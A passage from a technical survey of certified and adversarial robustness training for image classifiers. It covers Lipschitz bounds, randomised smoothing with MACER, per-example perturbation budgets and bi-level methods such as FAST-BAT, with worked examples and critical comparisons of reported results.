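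Xu and colleagues object that the sampled point is generally not the nearest one, so the method does not increase the radius directly. In the linear example, the sampled point $(3,-1)$ is on the boundary, 5 units from the input, while the radius is 4. Lowering the second weight from 4 to 3.9 moves the sampled point to a distance of about 5.016, which counts as progress, but the radius falls to 3.983.

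The distance to a sampled boundary point is never smaller than the radius, so any error in this surrogate is also an overestimate. How much this matters depends on how close the sampling comes to the nearest boundary point. Atzmon and colleagues report robust accuracy comparable to that of the best methods at the time on small and medium-sized networks.

### Linear regions of ReLU networks

For a ReLU network, one extra calculation turns the linearised radius into a guarantee. The network is exactly linear as long as no hidden unit switches on or off. If unit $k$ receives the input $s_k(x)$, the nearest point at which some unit would switch is at distance

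$$d_{\text{region}}(x)=\min_k\frac{|s_k(x)|}{\|\nabla_x s_k(x)\|_q}.$$

Closer than this, the linear estimate is exact. An error can therefore occur no sooner than the smaller of the two distances:

$$r(x,y;\theta)\;\ge\;\min\big(d_{\text{region}},\,r_{\text{lin}}\big),$$

where $r_{\text{lin}}$ is the smallest ratio over the rival classes. If $r_{\text{lin}}\le d_{\text{region}}$, then $r_{\text{lin}}$ is the radius itself (ignoring the limits on pixel values). Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein trained networks in 2019 by penalising both distances when they were small.

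If the logit margin is $4-0.5x-2.5\max(0,x-1)$ and the input is at $x=0$, the slope there is $-0.5$, so the linearised radius is 8. But a hidden unit switches on at $x=1$ and makes the slope six times as steep, so the first error is at about $x=2.17$. The guaranteed bound is the smaller of the distance to that switch and the linearised radius, which is $\min(1,8)=1$.

Flattening the slope at the input can't raise the bound by itself, because that changes only $r_{\text{lin}}$, and here the unit that switches at 1 sets the bound. To raise the bound above 1, training has to move that switching point, even though the error is more than twice as far from the input.

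To certify a distance of 0.5, training would have to make the deep network completely linear within 0.5 of the image, although robustness requires only that the prediction stay the same there. A single unit among thousands can keep the bound close to zero, and each $\nabla_x s_k$ needs its own gradient calculation.

### Dividing by a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function can change anywhere. If the gap between the scores of the true class and class $j$ changes by at most $L_{yj}$ per unit of distance, an attacker has to travel at least $(z_y-z_j)/L_{yj}$ to close it. Therefore

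$$r(x,y;\theta)\;\ge\;\min_{j\neq y}\frac{z_y(x;\theta)-z_j(x;\theta)}{L_{yj}}.$$

This bound has the same form as the linearised radius, but uses the steepest slope anywhere instead of the slope at one point. In the $1-x^2$ example, if inputs are limited to $[-1, 1]$, the slope never exceeds 2 and the bound is $0.99/2\approx0.50$, compared with a true radius of 0.9.

Computing the smallest valid Lipschitz constant for a deep network is hard, so training relies on an upper bound. The usual bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms, the most each layer can stretch its input, an approach used at least since the Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama in 2018. The product is quick to compute but far too large, because it assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as possible in the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive.

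Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, tighten the bound by splitting each ReLU unit into two parts, $\max(0,s)=\tfrac12 s+\tfrac12|s|$. The first part is linear, so the matrices on either side of it can be multiplied out before taking a norm, and any cancellation between them counts. Only the second part needs the product of norms. For a network with one hidden layer, $W_1\max(0,W_0x)$, this gives

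$$L\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\|W_1W_0\|+\tfrac12\,\|W_1\|\,\|W_0\|,$$

which is never larger than the plain product $\|W_1\|\|W_0\|$. For example, the function $\max(0,2x)-\max(0,x)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The plain product gives 3.16 and the split gives 2.08.

For deeper networks, Fazlyab and colleagues apply the split recursively. The number of matrix norms grows with the square of the number of layers, but computing them in parallel on a GPU takes roughly as long as computing the plain product.

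They also bound the difference between two scores directly. Earlier methods bounded the whole network and multiplied the result by $\sqrt2$, or added the constants of the two classes. On their trained CIFAR-10 network, the whole-network version averages 139.75 with the plain product and 23.43 with the split. Bounding the score differences directly lowers the average to 11.26, so the same logit gaps certify distances about twelve times as large as with the plain product.

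Training has no inner loop. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus a term that decreases as the bound grows, which is added only for correctly classified images. To smooth the minimum over classes, Fazlyab and colleagues use a soft minimum of distances, like the speech method in the previous section, with a parameter $t$ in place of $1/\tau$. With ten classes and $t=10$, the soft minimum could be 0.22 below the true minimum, so $t$ has to be fairly large when the distances of interest are small.

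The bound never exceeds the radius, so training cannot make it too high. But training can raise the bound without making the network more robust. For example, rewriting $\max(0,2x)-\max(0,x)$ as $\max(0,x)$ leaves the function unchanged, but lowers the estimated constant from 2.08 to 1 and doubles the certified distance. A more serious problem is that the constant is global, so training has to limit the slope everywhere, including in regions that contain no images, and this restricts what the network can learn.

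Fazlyab and colleagues trained small convolutional networks and measured clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD, and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose lower bound on the radius exceeds the perturbation budget. The rival method in the table computes Lipschitz constants around each image, and for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet it also uses a different activation function.

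| Dataset and $\ell_2$ budget | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Local Lipschitz bounds | 96.3% | 78.2% | 55.8% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 96.3% | 88.0% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Ordinary | 87.5% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Local Lipschitz bounds | 77.4% | 70.4% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 74.8% | 72.3% | 64.2% |
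| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | Local Lipschitz bounds | 36.9% | 33.3% | 23.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 24.0% | 23.0% | 18.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of 64.2% was the highest in the comparison, slightly above the 63.8% of a much larger network built from layers with limited Lipschitz constants. The budget was 36/255, or about 0.14, which is less than a third of the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Clean accuracy was almost 13 points lower than that of the ordinary network.

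The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. The gap between them is 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 points on MNIST, where the budget is larger. On MNIST, either the bound fails to certify many robust images or PGD misses many errors.

On Tiny ImageNet, the paper's certified accuracy is 5.4 points lower than with local bounds, and its clean accuracy is 13 points lower. These gaps contradict its description of the results as on par with the best methods. Fazlyab and colleagues acknowledge that global constants can be too conservative, and that pairwise bounds take a lot of computation when there are many classes. Two hundred classes have 19,900 pairs, compared with 45 for ten.

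### The certified radius of a smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee without analysing the network's layers at all. It replaces the base network $f$ with a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and returns the class that $f$ predicts most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most frequent class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed prediction cannot change within the $\ell_2$ distance

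$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If that class is the true one, $R$ is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's robustness radius.

With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the inverse values are about 1.28 and $-1.28$, so $R=0.125\times2.56\approx0.32$.

The worst case for the top class is a base network with a flat decision boundary at a right angle to the attack. Moving the image a distance $t$ towards that boundary lowers the probability of the top class from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-t/\sigma)$, which is the largest drop possible for any base network with the same $p_A$. The runner-up's probability can likewise rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+t/\sigma)$. These two limits both equal 0.5 at $t=0.32$, so the prediction can change only beyond that distance.

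The bound can be very tight. In the $1-x^2$ example, the base classifier is correct between $-1$ and 1. With $\sigma=0.25$, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.898 at $x=0.1$, where the smoothed classifier's true radius is 0.9.

For large images, $R$ describes only the smoothed classifier. The base network may have errors much closer to the image, so the guarantee applies only if the user runs the smoothed classifier, which needs many noisy copies per prediction. The noise is also large. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma=0.25$ has a typical $\ell_2$ length of about 14, more than 40 times the certified radius of 0.32.

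The exact probabilities are unknown, so certification estimates them by sampling. A common version, which *RRISE* (2026) describes, computes $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ using a lower confidence bound on $p_A$. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) notes that this one-sided radius is never larger than the two-sided one, because $p_B$ is at most $1-p_A$. If the top class has probability 90% and the runner-up has 5%, the two-sided radius is 0.37 and the one-sided radius is 0.32.

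Sampling also limits the certifiable radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, a 99.9% lower confidence bound on $p_A$ is about 0.99993. With $\sigma=0.25$, this gives a radius of 0.95, however robust the classifier is.

### Maximising the certified radius with MACER

Cohen and colleagues trained the base network on noisy images with ordinary cross-entropy. In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) put the certified radius into the training loss. They note that computing the exact $\ell_1$ radius of a deep network is NP-hard and expect the same for $\ell_2$, so they maximise a lower bound.

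Counting how often each class wins gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes none of the counts. MACER therefore averages the network's softmax probabilities over $k$ noisy copies of the input and applies the formula for $R$ to the averages. It multiplies the scores by 16 before the softmax, so that most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and each average is close to the fraction of copies that class wins.

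If $\hat p_y$ is the averaged probability of the true class and $\hat p_j$ that of the strongest rival, the loss for one image is

$$-\log\hat p_y+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma}{2}\max\Big(0,\;\gamma-\big[\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_y)-\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_j)\big]\Big),$$

where the second term applies only if the average gives the correct label. This is the hinge loss of Max-Margin Adversarial training with a certified radius in place of the searched one, and a cap of $d_{\max}=\gamma\sigma/2$. Zhai and colleagues use $\gamma=8$, so the cap is 1 for $\sigma=0.25$, just above the largest radius that sampling can certify.

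The cap also keeps the gradients finite. The slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ is 5.7 at a probability of 0.9 but about 2,500 at 0.9999, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. Without a cap, the images that are already safest would dominate the weight update.

During training, the radius is estimated from 16 noisy copies of each image on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, so it may be too high or too low. The final guarantee does not rely on this estimate, because the finished classifier is certified separately with many more samples.

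Zhai and colleagues compared MACER with training on noisy images alone, and with SmoothAdv, which trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images certified at several $\ell_2$ radii, and the mean certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. All the networks are ResNet-110s.

| $\sigma$ | Training | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Mean certified radius |
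|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noise only | 75% | 43% | 26% | 0% | 0.416 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 74% | 57% | 47% | 0% | 0.538 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 81% | 59% | 43% | 0% | 0.556 |
| 0.50 | Noise only | 65% | 41% | 32% | 9% | 0.491 |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 50% | 44% | 40% | 29% | 0.709 |
| 0.50 | MACER | 66% | 53% | 46% | 19% | 0.726 |

MACER's mean certified radius is much larger than that of training on noise alone, but only 2–3% larger than SmoothAdv's. At $\sigma=0.5$, MACER classifies 66% of images correctly and certifies 19% at a radius of 1.5, compared with 50% and 29% for SmoothAdv. A user who cares about large perturbations would therefore choose SmoothAdv despite its lower mean.

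Zhai and colleagues compared MACER with the SmoothAdv model that had the largest mean radius out of hundreds, so a weak baseline did not bias the comparison of means towards MACER.

MACER's clearer advantage was speed. At $\sigma=0.25$, training on ImageNet took 118 hours on four GPUs, compared with 193 for SmoothAdv. On CIFAR-10, MACER took 62 hours and SmoothAdv took 83, even though MACER trained for almost three times as many epochs. When MACER trained for 150 epochs, the same number as SmoothAdv, it did about as well as SmoothAdv in a quarter of the time.

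MACER takes much more computation than training on noise alone. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) puts the gain in mean certified radius at 10–20%, for more than ten times the training computation. In Zhai and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$, the mean radius grew by 34% and training took 47 times as long. On ImageNet, the radius grew by 16% and training took about twice as long, partly because MACER used two noisy copies per image instead of 16.

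### Certified radii in 2025 and 2026

Six years after MACER, randomised smoothing still depends on special training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy falls sharply on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the base network is trained only on clean images. Training on noise fixes this, but it takes more computation and lowers clean accuracy, and an off-the-shelf network can't be usefully certified without it.

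Choosing the noise level $\sigma$ is a related problem. In MACER's CIFAR-10 results, raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1 increases the share of images certified at a radius of 1 from 0% to 32%, but lowers accuracy from 81% to 45%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses $\sigma$ separately for each image, using a second network trained to predict the best level. To build that network's training data, it estimates the certified radius of every image at several noise levels, using far fewer samples than a real certification.

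The formula for $R$ assumes the same $\sigma$ at the image and at every perturbed version of it. The second network, which sets $\sigma$, therefore needs a certified radius of its own, or an attacker could change the noise level instead of the label. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* enlarges this radius with consistency regularisation, a training penalty from 2020. A strong penalty targets a larger radius than necessary and may restrict the network too much, but a weak one that targets only the necessary radius may not achieve it. Certified-radius training is now used for both the classifier and the network that sets its noise.

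Other recent work changes the certificate. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) certifies a classifier that takes a majority vote, with the formula

$$R=\sqrt{-2\sigma^2\ln\!\Big(1-\big(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\big)^2\Big)}.$$

For $\sigma=0.25$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives about 0.25, while the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives 0.32. Mean certified radii are therefore not directly comparable between papers that use different certificates.

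A lower bound is also only as reliable as its proof. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* examined a published method, AuditVotes, that discards some of the noisy copies before voting. The method's theorem uses the probability of each label among the copies it keeps, but the proof concerns the probability that a copy is kept and also gets that label. If the method keeps half the copies, and 90% of those vote for one class and 10% for another, the theorem's probabilities (0.9 and 0.1) give a radius of 0.32 at $\sigma=0.25$, while the proof's (0.45 and 0.05) give 0.19.

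Certification remains slow. *RRISE* reports that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with up to 100,000 samples each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. It trains a surrogate network to predict the smoothed probabilities directly, then calibrates the predictions once so that the resulting radii are valid with high probability. Such calibration normally gives a guarantee across images like those in the calibration set, which is weaker than a guarantee for each image. Such a surrogate might also make the certified radius fast enough to compute that it could be used in training at every update, but the surrogate would have to stay accurate as the classifier's weights change.

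## Using the radius only to set each example's budget

The robustness radius can also guide training without appearing in the objective. In this weaker use, the training code estimates how far it can push each image $x_i$ before the prediction changes, turns the estimate into a budget $\epsilon_i$, and runs min-max training with that budget:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon_i}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

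The budgets stay constant during each weight update, so Danskin's theorem applies as it does for a ball of fixed size, and training doesn't need the gradient of the radius. But the objective changes whenever the budgets do. The loss can fall because the network has become more robust or because the budgets have shrunk, and it would be lowest with every budget at zero. A separate rule therefore has to set the budgets, and published methods differ mainly in that rule.

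### Training on the closest adversarial example

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues designed the DDN attack to be fast enough for training (*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, 2018). For each image, their training method runs 100 iterations of DDN to search for the closest misclassified point. If that point is further away than a preset maximum, the method shortens the perturbation to that maximum. The weight update then reduces the cross-entropy at the perturbed image. The method stores no budgets, and each search starts from the same initial size.

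When an image's radius exceeds the maximum, DDN training still perturbs the image by the maximum amount, whereas Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training uses only the clean loss for images whose radius exceeds its cap. For a misclassified image, 100 iterations of DDN shrink the perturbation to an $\ell_2$ length of about 0.006, so training uses an almost clean image.

Rony and colleagues say the method aims to push the decision boundary away from the image, and concede that it lacks the theoretical guarantees of min-max training. For images whose radius is within the maximum, the update is nearly the same as in MMA training, because both reduce the cross-entropy at a boundary point while holding that point fixed. DDN training is therefore close to training on the radius, although its stated loss does not contain the radius.

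On CIFAR-10, they trained a wide residual network for 200 epochs on clean images and 30 on DDN examples with a maximum $\ell_2$ size of 1. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 67.6% under the best of three attacks for each image (Carlini and Wagner, DeepFool and DDN). A network released by Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1%. The comparison seems biased towards DDN training, because the released network was probably trained for a different norm from the one tested. Its clean accuracy, 87.3%, matches that of the network Mądry and colleagues trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255.

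### Budgets that rise and fall

Instance-adaptive adversarial training, from Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, stores a budget for every training image and adjusts it once per epoch. In units of 1/255, the rule works as follows:

1. Run PGD with the stored budget plus 1.9. If the network still classifies the image correctly, this larger budget becomes the target.
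2. Otherwise, run PGD with the stored budget. If the network withstands that attack, the target is the stored budget, and if not, the target is the stored budget minus 1.9.
3. Move the stored budget a tenth of the way to the target.

A budget can therefore change by at most 0.19 per epoch and needs about 42 epochs to go from 8 to 16, so it follows the radius with a long delay. The weight update uses ordinary min-max training for correctly classified images and training on clean images for the others. No upper-level objective rewards larger budgets.

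Balaji and colleagues wanted higher clean accuracy at a given level of robustness. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with per-example budgets reached 87.26% accuracy on clean images, compared with 83.20% for fixed-budget training. Under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255, its accuracy was 41.16%, compared with 42.36% for fixed-budget training. The average budget settled at around 11/255, so the gain in clean accuracy did not come from smaller budgets overall.

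The trade-off is clearer on ImageNet, where the baseline was trained with a fixed budget of 16/255. With a ResNet-50, the adaptive method scored 62.71% on clean images and 22.72% at 16/255, while the baseline scored 50.99% and 35.82%. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 16/255, with linear interpolation between the results at 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, accuracy was 49.7% for the adaptive method and 47.0% for the baseline. The attacks targeted a random wrong class, which makes them easier to withstand than attacks that accept any error.

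### Budgets that only rise, with softened labels

*CAT* (Customized Adversarial Training; Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger of large budgets with a toy data set in which a straight line separates two classes with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 finds nearly the best line. With a budget of 4, balls around examples of opposite classes overlap, so training fails to fit some examples and the boundary becomes much worse. With individual budgets, the boundary stays close to the best line.

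Besides causing overlap, large budgets can make a network generalise less well, even when it can fit the larger perturbations. Three VGG-16 networks, an older type of image classifier, were trained on CIFAR-10 with fixed budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and each was tested at 0.01. Robust accuracy on training images was above 99% in all three cases, but on test images it fell from 69.79% to 66.04% as the training budget grew.

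CAT starts every budget at zero. Each time it visits an image, it attacks it with the stored budget plus 0.005 (about 1.3/255). If the attack fails, the budget rises by 0.005, up to a limit of 8/255. Otherwise it stays the same. An image reaches the limit after seven failed attacks. Since budgets never fall, it stays there even if the network later becomes vulnerable to attacks on it. Training on images at the limit is the same as fixed-budget training, apart from the labels.

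CAT also softens the label as the budget grows, on the grounds that a good classifier should be undecided at the boundary. At 8/255, the true class keeps about 69% of the label's weight, and the rest is split randomly among all the classes.

Cheng and colleagues constrain $\epsilon_i$ in their objective to be the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds, which is the robustness radius. The objective resembles the radius problem, but its upper level minimises the loss within that radius and does not reward a larger one. The code alternates between updating the weights and adjusting the budgets, and does not account for how the radius depends on the weights.

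A wide residual network trained with the better of CAT's two losses reached 89.61% on clean CIFAR-10 images. At 8/255, it scored 73.16% under 20-step PGD and 71.67% under an attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss. These robustness figures are probably much too high. If they had held under AutoAttack, CAT would have been 5 points ahead of the March 2021 model that led the early RobustBench leaderboard. With cross-entropy alone, CAT scored 73.38% under PGD but 61.88% under the attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which also suggests that PGD missed many errors.

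Most of the reported gain came from combining individual budgets with softened labels. When Cheng and colleagues used either one alone on a VGG-16, robust accuracy was not much better than with standard adversarial training.

### Stopping the attack soon after it succeeds

Friendly adversarial training (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*) runs PGD on each image until the network misclassifies it, continues for $\tau$ more steps, and trains on the result. The method sets no explicit budget for each image. It finds how many steps an error requires, and does so again each time it trains on the image. If PGD finds no error, it runs for its full length within the overall budget $\epsilon$.

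The method has its own lower-level problem. Among the misclassified points within the budget, it looks for the one with the lowest loss. With cross-entropy, one can write this as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad m(x+\delta,y;\theta)\le-\rho,$$

where $\rho>0$ requires the network to be wrong by a certain logit margin. The constraint is almost the same as in the radius problem, but the objective is the loss instead of the distance. In the linear example used earlier, the boundary points $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(3,-1)$ have the same loss, so this criterion would not distinguish them even though the second is 25% further from the input. PGD tends to find nearby errors only because it starts at the image and moves in a direction that raises the loss quickly.

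For the upper level, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the share of inputs with an error inside the budget. The bound is the average clean loss plus an average attacked loss. The attacked loss is the lowest loss plus $\rho$ where such an error exists and the highest loss where none does. The basic method minimises only an approximation of the attacked loss. The bound justifies training against a fixed budget but doesn't imply that the radius will grow.

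The attack becomes longer as training goes on, because the network takes more steps to fool. Early on, most images receive small perturbations, so training can use a larger budget without collapsing. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 collapsed above a budget of about 0.06, or 15/255, while training with early stopping and $\tau=0$ or 1 did not. A wide residual network trained with early stopping and a budget of 16/255 scored 87.00% on clean images and 49.86% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy under PGD was 4 points higher than that of the network of Mądry and colleagues, and its clean accuracy was almost the same.

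### Budgets from the network's confidence

Searching for each image's radius takes extra attacks, which one can avoid by guessing the radius from the prediction on the clean image. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, set

$$\epsilon_i=\frac{8}{255}\,e^{\alpha d_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the probability of the true class minus the highest other probability. With $\alpha=0.58$, the formula allows budgets from about 4.5/255 for a confident error to 14.3/255 for a confident correct prediction. The code recalculates the budget on every visit and otherwise leaves the min-max objective unchanged.

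The formula measures confidence, which depends on the scale of the scores, as the logit margin does. In a two-class network, multiplying the scores by 10 can raise a score gap from 0.5 to 5. This increases $d_i$ from 0.24 to 0.99 and the budget from 9.2/255 to 14.2/255, even though the decision boundary hasn't moved.

A second version replaces $d_i$ with the root-mean-square difference between the true class's probability and every class's probability. With ten classes, an image that the network confidently misclassifies gets $d_i\approx0.32$, while an image with equal probabilities for all classes gets $d_i=0$. The confident error therefore receives the larger budget, although Fakorede and colleagues argue that misclassified images should get smaller budgets.

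The argument relies on a theorem that images with a higher clean loss also gain more loss from a perturbation of fixed size. The proof uses a linear approximation and assumes that a higher loss always means a larger input gradient. That assumption holds for a two-class linear classifier but not for deep networks in general. For example, an image with $p_y=0.8$ and a soft logit margin slope of 5 has a larger loss gradient than one with $p_y=0.5$ and a slope of 1, despite its lower loss.

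The method trains with a fixed budget of 4/255 for 80 epochs, then gives each example its own budget for the last 30. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with the first version scored 54.16% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 51.92% for standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 86.82% compared with 86.21%.

This is stronger evidence than the PGD results for CAT, but it does not show that individual budgets caused the gain. With $\alpha=0.1$, all budgets lie between 7.2/255 and 8.8/255, and robust accuracy was 51.67%. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.58 spread the budgets out but probably also raised their average, because a network at that stage classifies most training images correctly. A run with a uniform budget of the same average size would separate the two effects.

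A 2026 successor uses confidence in single-step training, which replaces PGD with one large step. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, rank the images in each batch by the probability of the true class. With their settings and a batch of 128, the eight or so least confident images get a budget near 4/255, a similar number of the most confident get about 12/255, and all the others get 8/255. (The paper says that the ranking runs from most to least confident, which would reverse the budgets, but its text and experiments make the intention clear.)

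A ResNet-18 trained with the new method scored 59.33% under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.41% for the single-step method it builds on. The new method also changes the labels and adds a penalty, so the budgets explain only part of the gain. PGD figures may also be several points too high. In the same comparison, an older method called MART scored 53.53% under 50-step PGD and 47.74% under AutoAttack.

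### When a small budget keeps an example fragile

An image with a small radius gets a small budget, so training does less to protect it. Its radius may then stay small, which would keep its budget small too.

Suppose an image has a radius of 2/255 and its soft logit margin falls by 0.4 for each 1/255 of perturbation. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the margin has magnitude $1-p_y$ at the perturbed image, which is 0.92 with a budget of 8/255 and 0.50 with a budget of 2/255. The smaller gradient may be acceptable, because the smaller perturbation ends at the boundary, where raising the margin directly increases the radius. With a budget of zero, the magnitude falls to 0.31 and the loss acts only on the clean image, where the margin can rise without moving the boundary. The risk is therefore greatest when budgets fall well below the radius.

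Each method limits this risk in its own way:

| Method | Lowest budget for a correctly classified image | Protection against budgets that stay small |
|---|---|---|
| DDN training | No lower limit | New search on every visit, after training on clean images |
| Instance-adaptive training | 4/255 on ImageNet | Initial epochs with a uniform budget |
| CAT | About 1.3/255 | Budgets never fall, and each attack exceeds the stored budget until it reaches the limit |
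| Friendly adversarial training | One attack step | New attack on every visit, with $\tau$ steps past the first error |
| Fakorede and colleagues | 8/255 | The formula gives smaller budgets only to misclassified images |
| Zhao and colleagues | About 4/255 | Stronger penalty on images with small budgets |

The penalty in the last row discourages changes in the network's output between the start and end of the attack step. It is 3.8 times as strong for a misclassified image with the smallest budget as for a correctly classified one with the largest budget.

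Balaji and colleagues provide the best evidence of this risk. They report that budgets shrink rapidly if adaptation begins at once, because a network with random weights gets most images wrong. They therefore begin with 5 or 10 epochs at a uniform 8/255 on the CIFAR data sets. Without this phase, robust accuracy fell from 41.16% to 38.08% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and from 24.36% to 13.71% for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 68.80% to 75.48%, so some of the loss is the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But the large effect of a few early epochs suggests that budgets do not recover easily from a bad start.

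Some images should keep a small budget. Balaji and colleagues found that many images with small budgets were ambiguous even to people, and that perturbations of 16/255 made them look like another class. But the rule depends only on the network's behaviour, so it can't distinguish these images from clear ones that the network has not yet learned.

Zhao and colleagues divided each batch of 128 images into 32 groups by confidence and lowered one group's budget from 8/255 to 4/255. Lowering it for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and robust accuracy under PGD attack by 0.47 points. This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that budgets for images near the decision boundary hardly affect robustness. Larger budgets for low-confidence images could make training collapse. The experiment used single-step training, which is unusually prone to collapse, so the benefit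 of smaller budgets may be less with PGD training.

Average accuracy also can't show whether the images with small budgets remained fragile. To test that, one could pick clear images whose budgets are small early on, then continue training from the same weights once with individual budgets and once with a uniform budget. If self-confirmation is a serious problem, those images should end up with smaller radii under individual budgets.

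## Bi-level methods that keep a fixed budget, and solvers that might be carried over

Several papers use the term bi-level for adversarial training methods that don't use the radius. These methods keep one budget for every image, and the attack optimises a different loss from the one that training minimises. They also have to calculate the response derivative or do without it, and some of their techniques for this might also apply to the radius problem.

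Liang and colleagues cite FAST-BAT, a method from Zhang and colleagues, when they say that one can train on the min-radius form through bi-level optimisation. But FAST-BAT's lower level minimises an attack loss inside a ball of fixed size, so although it is bi-level adversarial training, it does not train on the radius.

### The linearised attack in FAST-BAT

Zhang and colleagues designed FAST-BAT to improve on FAST-AT, which replaces PGD with a single signed gradient step from a random starting point. Their general problem is

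$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta\in\mathcal C}A(\theta,\delta),$$

where $A$ is the attack loss and $\mathcal C$ contains the perturbations that stay within the budget and keep the pixel values valid. Setting $A=-L$ gives the usual min-max problem.

They show that FAST-AT solves a simplified version of this problem. Its attack depends on the weights only through the signs of the input-gradient, and a small weight change normally flips none of them. The perturbation therefore doesn't change, so the response derivative is zero and the ordinary weight update is enough.

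FAST-BAT uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. If $a=\nabla_\delta A(\theta,z)$ is the gradient at a starting perturbation $z$, the lower level becomes

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta\in\mathcal C}\;a^\top(\delta-z)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta-z\|_2^2 .$$

Without the quadratic term, the solution would sit at a corner of the ball and jump to another corner whenever an entry of $a$ changed sign. The quadratic term makes the solution unique and continuous in $a$. Each pixel can be solved separately by taking the step $z-a/\lambda$ and clipping the result to the allowed range.

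The response derivative follows from this formula. A clipped pixel stays at its limit when the weights change slightly, so its derivative is zero. For an unclipped pixel,

$$\frac{d\delta_i^*}{d\theta}=-\frac1\lambda\,\nabla_\theta a_i .$$

For example, suppose $z=0$, $1/\lambda=20$, the limit is 0.03, and two pixels have gradients of $-0.001$ and $-0.004$. The unclipped steps are 0.02 and 0.08, and clipping makes the perturbation $(0.02, 0.03)$. If a weight update lowers both gradients by 0.0001, the first pixel's perturbation rises to 0.022 and the second's stays at 0.03.

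Zhang and colleagues obtain their formula by assuming that the attack loss has no curvature in the input, and they evaluate the gradient at $\delta^*$ instead of $z$. The linearised objective doesn't need this assumption, because its curvature is exactly $\lambda$. Including the network's curvature made training 35% slower and raised accuracy under PGD only from 48.83% to 49.13%.

### Does the response derivative matter when the losses are opposites?

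In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues argue that the response term matters even when $A=-L$. They agree that the term vanishes without constraints, because the loss is flat at its maximum. But the loss can still have a slope at the solution when there is a budget, so they conclude that one cannot drop the term in general.

This conclusion conflicts with Danskin's theorem and with two conditions in the paper's derivation. At an exact solution, the loss can have a nonzero slope only in pixels at a limit, and those pixels do not change when the weights change slightly. The response term is the sum of each pixel's slope times its change, so it is zero.

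The term survives in FAST-BAT because the linearised attack does not find an exact solution. An unclipped pixel stops where the quadratic term balances the slope, so the loss is generally still rising there. With opposite losses, the response term then becomes

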